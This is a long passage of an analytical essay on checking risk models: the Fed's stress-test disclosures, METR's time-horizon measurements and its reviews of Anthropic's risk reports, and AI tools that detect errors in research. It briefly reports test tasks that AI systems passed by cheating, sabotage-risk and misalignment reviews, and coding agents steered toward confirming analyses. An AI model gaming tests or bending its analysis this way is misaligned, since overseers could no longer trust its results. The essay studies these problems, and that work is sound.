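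On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when applying the Phase V results, but did not withdraw the results. It promised a new method by the end of 2026 and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on future scenarios. It also reminded banks that they were responsible for their own risk management. As of 19 October 2026, the NGFS publications list included no new long-term scenarios. Until new ones appear, a bank that wants the network's long-run estimates of physical losses has to choose between figures based on a retracted paper and the older, lower figures they replaced.

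## 2013 to 2026: Risk models that are only partly public

Outsiders could trace the fault in the Potsdam study to Uzbekistan because the authors had released their data and code. Some organisations have legitimate reasons to keep part of a model private. A bank that knows the full model used to set its capital requirement can rearrange its business to suit the model. Questions used to test AI systems lose most of their value once they enter the systems' training data. Other evidence could help a competitor or an attacker. But an organisation can also use any of these reasons to hide a mistake, so it matters how many errors outsiders could still catch.

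### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has tested whether the largest banks would survive a hypothetical severe recession. Its models project each bank's losses, and the further a bank's capital would fall, the larger the buffer it must hold. For years the Fed published the results but described the models only in outline. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, said in a 2013 speech that this was partly because banks that knew the models might copy them instead of building their own, and a single mistake could then mislead them all.

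The more common worry is that banks will game the tests. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor who led its bank supervision until February 2025, expects banks that can see the models to optimise their balance sheets to pass the test, instead of preparing for a wide range of shocks. In an invented example, a published model predicts a 5% loss on mortgages above 80% of the house's value and a 3% loss on smaller ones. A bank with $10 billion of loans at 81% could swap them for the same amount at 79%. Its projected losses would fall from $500 million to $300 million, though its real risk would hardly change.

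Banks could exploit a model even without such a sharp edge. Suppose that 20 kinds of loan would all lose 5% in a recession, and that the model's estimates scatter around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A bank that doesn't know the model will hold a mixture, and the errors will mostly cancel. A bank that knows it can buy whichever kind has the lowest projected loss, and that projection will be about 3.1% on average. Random errors that did little harm while the model was secret would make the system look safer than it is. Haber raised the same problem, known as the optimizer's curse, with GiveWell, but here banks can profit from the errors.

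Banks complained that the Fed was setting their capital requirements with a calculation they could not inspect. In December 2024, groups including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association sued the Fed. According to Hintze (2026), they objected to opaque models that gave volatile results. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), the two sides then asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared to disclose its models.

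In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited comments on the models and proposed a process for disclosing later changes. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as head of supervision, was disappointed that these steps had taken a lawsuit. She criticised the programme's "limited transparency" and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. He predicted that the projections would become too optimistic, partly through gaming and partly because the Fed would choose less cautious models.

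Bowman makes a strong point about appeals. The bidders for Britain's west coast railway were in the same position in 2012, and the errors in that model were real. But banks have a reason to report only the errors that make their requirements too high. If a model has ten errors that raise requirements and ten that lower them, and the banks find and report five of the errors that raise them, correcting those five will lower the requirements even though every correction is right. Other people can comment too, but few of them have as much money at stake.

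Barr also warned that models would "ossify" if every change had to go through public comment, according to Orrick (2025). The first round of comments did cause a delay. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new ones. It ran the 2026 test mostly on the 2025 models, and the results had no effect on the buffers. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented and called the buffers outdated. Later changes may not take as long, because this was the first time the public had examined every model.

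The Federal Reserve (2026) made the changes final on 30 September. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the vote was six to one, with Barr again opposed. Every year the Fed will ask for comments on its scenarios and any material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the worse result will count, which should make it harder to prepare for just one. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results.

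The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half. Averaging could do that without any improvement in the models. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its two-year average changes by:

(x₂ + x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If the results vary independently around a steady level, x₃ − x₁ is typically as large as the change from one year to the next, so the average typically moves half as much as the yearly results. Smaller swings therefore cannot be used to judge whether public comment has made the models more accurate.

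The Federal Reserve's web page *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* now offers scenarios, data files and model documentation. Outsiders can use these to look for bad assumptions or calculate losses on a hypothetical portfolio. To reproduce a real bank's result, they would also need the detailed loan records that banks give the Fed in confidence. A bank has its own records and can check its own result, so publication helps the banks more than it helps anyone else.

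Another solution, which PwC attributes to Barr, is to set capital buffers by fixed rules and stop tying them to the test. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set requirements. Banks would then gain much less from gaming a published model and have less reason to spend money looking for its errors.

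### Public code and private tasks

METR publishes the code and results behind its time horizons, the measure that *AI 2027* extrapolated, but keeps most of the test tasks private. Of the 228 tasks in the version it introduced in early 2026, 34 (15%) are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. If an AI system had seen the other tasks and their solutions in training, its score would partly measure memory.

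Anyone can refit METR's curves, because the public files record how each AI system did on each task, but outsiders can't read the private tasks to check for confusing instructions or faulty scoring programs. While preparing the new version, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, in some cases because a fault let an AI pass by cheating. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it put at eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the other 26.

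Horizons had also doubled faster on the new task set since 2023, every 131 days compared with 165 on the old one. METR described this as 20% faster progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but that makes progress 26% faster.

On METR's curve, an AI system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

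The program is supposed to choose the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, which means maximising:

L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, and w gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. But METR explains that until 3 March 2026 the program maximised 10L − β². Statisticians often include a penalty like the β² term to stop a curve from following noise too closely. Here it penalised steep curves more than flat ones, so the program produced a smaller β and a slightly worse fit.

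An invented example shows what that does to the horizon. Suppose an AI system completes two thirds of four-hour tasks, and the curve has to pass through that point:

| Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.7 | 10.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0.6 | 12.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 0.5 | 16 hours | 1 hour |

A strong system passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises that horizon. For a weak system, most of the data come from tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and flattening the curve lowers the horizon. By flattening the curves, the penalty made old systems look worse and new ones look better. It also lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all systems.

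Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the earlier figures had been up to 25% too high. At a doubling time of about four months, that difference equals only five or six weeks of progress. METR's program still includes the penalty but now multiplies L by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

### Twelve hours or seven

Having found one mistake, METR looked for other choices that could have affected the results. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had the longest 50% horizon at the time. Few tasks were hard enough to show where this model's ability ran out, so its horizon was the most sensitive to the analysis:

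| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 hours |
| All tasks, with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| All tasks, with an adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, a better performance gives a shorter horizon. The curve assumes that a capable system almost never fails a very short task. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, the chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 700. AI systems make more silly mistakes than that, and the program can account for them only by lowering β, which flattens the curve. With a β of 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 50. When METR's analyst replaced the silly mistakes with successes, the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

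A handful of public research engineering tasks account for nearly all of the drop to about seven hours on private tasks. METR concluded that the result probably shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon, since most other systems' horizons changed by 5% to 10% without the public tasks. The drop could also mean that Anthropic had trained the model on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, METR's simple checks found no memorised answers, and the model did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR's explanation seems likelier, but a reader has to take Anthropic's word about the training data.

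The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are often overestimates, which tends to inflate the horizons of the best systems. METR's correction is rough because it relies on adding more noise to the data, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise.

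METR found that most reasonable choices give results within its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. But nearly all alternatives lower this model's 50% horizon, so 12 hours was probably too high. The drop to seven hours equals about three months of progress at the recent rate. That difference matters much less for a forecast of the next decade than for a claim about one model.

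### Four curves and one data file

The choice of growth curve matters far more for a forecast. An outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used a method from school testing that gives each task its own difficulty as well as its length. Four growth curves fitted the data equally well but gave very different dates for reaching long horizons at 50% success:

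| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling of the horizon | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

titotal had made a similar point about *AI 2027* by drawing six curves through METR's points. The reanalysis adds a measure of how well each curve fits and a range for each date. For the 125-year horizon, the 95% range is June 2031 to October 2033 with steady doubling and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic curve. Publishing the other 85% of the tasks would not settle which curve is right, because the trouble is that all the curves agree about the past.

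The reanalysis also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. It said that METR had calculated something like a system's chance of success on a task of middling difficulty, when users need its chance on a task picked at random. The two differ because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with a 98% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The system's chance on a task picked at random is 69%, but its chance on a task of middling difficulty is about 85%.

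METR's researchers replied that their curve uses results from both easy and hard tasks, so it comes closer to the first. The reanalyst accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the new 80% horizons were so short because the reanalysis had treated guessed task lengths as being as reliable as human timings, so errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty. The public file does mark which lengths are guesses, but the statistician admitted that the label was not very clear. His own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The dispute could get this far because both sides had the same file, but the reanalyst lacked the individual human timings needed to go further.

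### METR inside Anthropic

METR also reviews companies' own risk reports, using evidence that the public can't see. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined a claim that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received both redacted and unredacted versions of the drafts.

Anthropic's report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) found problems with the sample size and the framing of the questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on further private evidence, including the survey questions and an internal review of the report. Anthropic had not published the questions, so readers of the public version could not have found the faults in them.

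METR got much more access for its next review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data on computing power and unreleased models, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

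They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
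| Index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall speed is 2 times the old rate, it would be about 1.2 times without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

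Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone using only the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The results for unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test those models.

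Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to print. That is plausible, since by his account METR's team had not expected much acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't tell whether they would have chosen the same interpretation, just as readers of WASH-1400 couldn't judge the importance of the missing section on quality control.

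### A factor of 1.97

METR compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found a problem that no one could have found from the public version alone. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

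The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private version did describe its central estimate as more likely too high than too low, but the public wording still understated the acceleration, because it placed the company below two when the true value might well have been on either side.

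The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

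### Who controls the reviewer's text

A company that gives a reviewer private evidence usually keeps some power over what the reviewer publishes. That power has differed a good deal between recent arrangements. The newest terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

| Arrangement | What the company can do |
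|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misaligned AI | Veto publication or redact any part |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information, though METR can disclose that it did so and whether findings depended on it |
| Six METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

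How much readers learn depends on the evidence a reviewer uses as well as on the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the harshest terms in the table, but they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. (Jurkovic had earlier helped to build the *AI 2027* model.) The November team had better terms but lost most of its best evidence to redaction, because more of that evidence was commercially valuable. Closer access makes a reviewer's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

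METR's right to disclose redactions therefore matters a lot. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust. Readers are better protected when a company may make only narrow redactions than when it may remove anything confidential, provided that it keeps to that limit. At OpenAI, the four assessors also work within scopes agreed with the company and can't report on subjects outside them.

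Anthropic compared the METR staff working there to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and punish a bank for withholding them, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. Having several assessors, as OpenAI does, gives some protection, but less if each examines a different subject. When their subjects overlap, their findings can be checked against each other, as Sentry's and NEODyS's impact probabilities are.

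Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted assessment and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A committee with its own technical staff could then check METR's reading of the evidence without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors. The Fed has long had similar access to banks' private records, along with the power to act on them. But the banks sued the Fed over calculations that nobody else could check, and a committee that kept its reasoning secret would invite the same complaint.

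## 2016 to 2026: Automated checks and paid searches for errors

Even a fully public model may go unchecked for a long time. Kotz and colleagues released the data and code for their climate damage study, and the test that exposed the Uzbek figures needed only about 80 runs of a finished program. But *Nature* did not publish the critique until 16 months after the study.

Careful checking can take weeks or months. The two researchers who rebuilt a published brain model spent three months on it. Checkers have little to publish if they find nothing wrong, and they may anger the original author if they find a mistake. After Ackerman criticised the FUND model, Tol wrote to Ackerman's employer accusing Ackerman of libel. In the abstract of their talk *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say that people discover most errors by coincidence and rarely have any incentive to look for them.

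### Paying people to look

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. In February 2024 the psychologists Malte Elson, of the University of Bern, and Ruben Arslan, of the University of Leipzig, started ERROR, a similar scheme for research. Elson's favourite argument for it, in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, was that the debt paper by Reinhart and Rogoff influenced European governments for three years before Herndon found the faulty spreadsheet.

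According to Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024), authors who submit a paper get 250 Swiss francs, and anyone who finds a mistake in it gets between 250 and 2,000. The starting budget of 250,000 francs would cover about 110 papers if each contained one mistake worth the top payment, or 500 if each contained one worth the lowest. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported that by the middle of 2024, reviewers had finished reviewing one paper and were working on 12 more. They found mistakes in the first, a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, but the journal's editor saw no need for a correction.

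ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree. This avoids most of the hostility and makes it easier to get the data, but authors who doubt their own work will presumably decline. The error rate reviewers find is therefore probably lower than the rate in the literature as a whole.

GiveWell had a more direct reason to pay, because errors in its estimates can send money to the wrong charities. Its 2022 Change Our Mind contest drew 49 entries, and GiveWell awarded two first prizes and several smaller ones. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose earlier criticism of the deworming estimate had helped to prompt the contest. That payment was between 0.25% and 1% of the funding GiveWell estimated was affected. Few journals or universities could make the same calculation, since they don't bear the consequences when a published number is wrong. The AI Futures Project also made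 small payments, of $500 each, for corrections to *AI 2027*, and the fixes moved the forecast by 27 months.

### Tests that need only the printed numbers

Some checks are simple enough for a program to run on thousands of papers without their data. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third. If a paper reports a t statistic of 1.95 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04, the p-value should be 0.06, so the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

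The program statcheck finds statistical test results in the text of a paper and recalculates the p-values. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts that Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran it on about 250,000 p-values in 2016 and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. In about one paper in eight, an inconsistency was large enough that it might have changed whether a result was significant. The program can't determine whether the p-value or the test statistic is the misprint.

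GRIM, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, tests whether a reported mean is possible. Suppose 20 people each rate something with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings gives 3.47.

This doesn't prove that anyone made up the data, because if one person skipped the question, the mean could be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. The test loses power as samples grow. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so GRIM catches about 80% of randomly mistyped means. With 50 people it catches half, and with 100 or more it catches none. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 psychology papers, and 36 of those had at least one mean that appeared impossible.

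GRIM also gives false alarms when a score combines several questions. If each of the 20 people answers five questions and the paper averages all 100 answers, a total of 347 gives exactly 3.47. Ian Hussey, Lukas Jung and Jamie Cummins asked developers about this at a meeting in Montreal in September 2026, where at least five groups were building tools that use GRIM. They report in *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (2026) that most of the developers they spoke to were unaware of the problem and only one had explicitly allowed for it. Jung develops a GRIM program, so he has an interest in criticising the others, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

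People still do much of this work paper by paper where the stakes are high. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a project called Audit Clinical Evidence, whose first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. By then, 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials.

### The Black Spatula Project

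Statcheck checks p-values and GRIM checks means of whole numbers, so neither would have caught the dropped zero in the black utensil paper. A language model can check a calculation in almost any form, and researchers soon showed that one could have found this error in seconds. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reported that the episode led to two projects that use AI to find errors. Steve Newman started one of them, the Black Spatula Project, in late 2024, and it had analysed about 500 papers by the time of the article.

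The Black Spatula Project says its volunteers set out to learn how many errors the models could find and how serious those errors were. They collected papers with proven errors and tried different instructions on models such as OpenAI's o1. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* put the cost at 15 cents to several dollars per paper and the false-alarm rate at around 10%.

A false alarm rate of 10% can mean that 10% of a checker's flags are wrong or that it flags 10% of sound papers. Suppose that 10 papers in 1,000 have an error that overturns the main result, and that the checker finds 8 of them. It will raise about one false flag under the first meaning but 99 under the second, in which case 93% of all its flags will be wrong.

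In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reported much worse results on a harder test. It used 83 published papers with 91 errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its flags were correct, so a reader would have had to check about 15 wrong flags for each correct one.

Automated checking had improved a lot by December 2025. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. After a second pass removed doubtful flags, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the average paper would have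 about 6.5 real mistakes.

They judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, but far fewer may have changed a conclusion. The checker had already flagged something substantive in each of the 60 papers, and "potentially substantive" included anything likely to confuse a typical reader. For example, one paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it was 0.3 million, but the error was in the description of the data and need not have affected the results.

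### What the newest checkers miss

Studies from 2026 mostly plant errors in papers and count how many the AI systems find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems, including one of their own, Skepthical. The best overall detection rate was 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, but it varied a good deal with the kind of error:

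| Kind of planted error | Example | Best rate, astrophysics | Best rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Two digits swapped | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | A flipped sign | 76% | 91% |
| General | An abstract that contradicts the paper | 82% | 84% |
| Citations | A cited paper's conclusion reversed | 47% | 60% |

Citation errors matter for risk estimates because many of the inputs come from other people's papers. The formula misread in the utensil study, for example, came from another team's paper. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had access to them but never downloaded any. It still did well on citations in machine learning, probably because its model had learned the literature in training. Reading the source isn't always enough, because the source can be wrong, as it was for one of the deworming errors.

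The instructions given to an AI checker also affect how many errors it finds. Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when the same model, with the same tools, was given long, detailed instructions. It wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts to test the papers' calculations under the detailed instructions, and none under the short request. Anyone who says that an AI has checked a risk estimate should therefore publish the instructions.

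Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best system caught 71, for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had similar success with planted errors in other fields. By Litvak's account, their best result was about 72%.

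Omissions have been among the most serious faults in risk models. The first *AI 2027* model, for example, left out the computing power for experiments. The systems in Litvak's test might do better with a list of what a complete paper should contain. The seven rules of sensitivity auditing give people roughly that kind of list.

Automated error detection is improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested 80 combinations of models and settings on economics papers that evaluate government policies. The best systems of early 2025 found about 30% of the errors, those of February 2026 found about five in six, and one released in July 2026 found 99%. The 99% figure applies to papers with only one error, of a type on a prepared list. Detection was worse when a paper had several errors, and the systems' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which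 papers still needed a human reader.

Models are also weaker at noticing when a paper's text overstates its results. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives results for 11 models on 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. Together the models found 90% of the issues, but even the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found every issue in only 46% of the papers. On average, the models found half of the issues in formal results but 35% of the overclaims in the prose. The only serious issue that every model missed was an overclaim. The graphs in the Executive Summary of the WASH-1400 reactor study misled readers similarly.

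### Proofs, physics and research proposals

AI systems work best when a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages that mathematicians wrote over decades. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced this version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

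They did this by translating the proof into a formal language, in which a small program can verify that each step follows from the earlier ones. The author's reputation does not affect the result, but the program checks only the formal statement, which may differ from the one in the paper. *KAPPA* (2026), which used this approach to find the known errors in three statistics papers, advises that a person confirm that the two statements match. AI systems audited 50 theorems that mathematicians had translated by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) and found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases the published theorem was false as stated, mostly because it lacked a trivial assumption.

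Without a formal proof, repeated AI checks can all miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft in which twelve rounds of checks with leading models found no error. A specialised system called OSVerify then found one that affected three places. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only once in 4,096 tries. The misses evidently had a common cause, as when several reactor pumps fail together. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and the company's own review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions still held.

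Models now correct people fairly often in quantitative work. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take an expert up to a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers had looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) similarly reports that nearly all the disputed official answers in a popular test of general knowledge were wrong.

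The models do much worse when nobody can calculate the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Experts had already judged the pairs, and the best model agreed with them 60% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. People were estimated to agree 77% of the time, so the experts' judgements are open to dispute. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it.

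Judging an assumption in a risk model, like judging a proposal, requires a sense of what is plausible and what matters. A current AI model could very probably have found the misplaced formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, or noticed that the graph on the *AI 2027* website did not match its caption. It would be much less reliable at judging whether AI progress will keep accelerating, or whether the grip of a spatula touches hot oil. GiveWell's experience with AI reviewers was similar.

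Testing assumptions often means rerunning a model in different ways, and AI agents can now do much of that work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that two coding agents reproduced a large share of published results from the original data and code. They also found that small changes in the wording of the request could push the agents to search for an analysis that confirmed a preferred answer. Giving the agents the published paper also biased their work when the result could not be reproduced. It is therefore better to withhold the published answer from an agent until it has finished a robustness test.

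### The cost of a false alarm

An automated checker can flag a possible error for a few cents, but the author may need an hour to respond. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that some researchers worry that false positives could harm people's reputations. At the rates Bianchi and colleagues measured, their checker would raise almost 2,000 false flags on 2,500 papers. If each took half an hour to refute, authors would spend nearly 1,000 hours on them.

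In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, for most systems, under 10% of flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models also made most of these judgements, so the figures are provisional. False mathematical flags are particularly annoying because it can take an expert to recognise them.

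Asking only whether a paper contains errors is almost useless, because nearly every paper probably does. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three freely available models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they were given from eight journals. The study treats this as a sign of poor judgement, and the models were far from the best available. But Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of the papers it checked, and most of its flags were correct. A useful report therefore has to say where an error is and what correcting it would change.

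*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes reviewing the reports that companies receive through bug bounties as slow and expensive, with a growing number of spam and AI-written submissions. Paying for each error found in research could also attract many such submissions, unless the organisers pay only for confirmed errors, as ERROR does by using reviewers.

Hussey and colleagues complain that people who judge published work with untested tools are holding authors to standards "that we ourselves do not meet". They want developers to validate the tools before running them on thousands of papers. It would also help if critics sent authors the calculation behind an alleged error. An author needs only a few seconds to check a claim that 7,000 times 60 is 420,000, but may need a day to answer a vague remark that the exposure estimate seems unsound.
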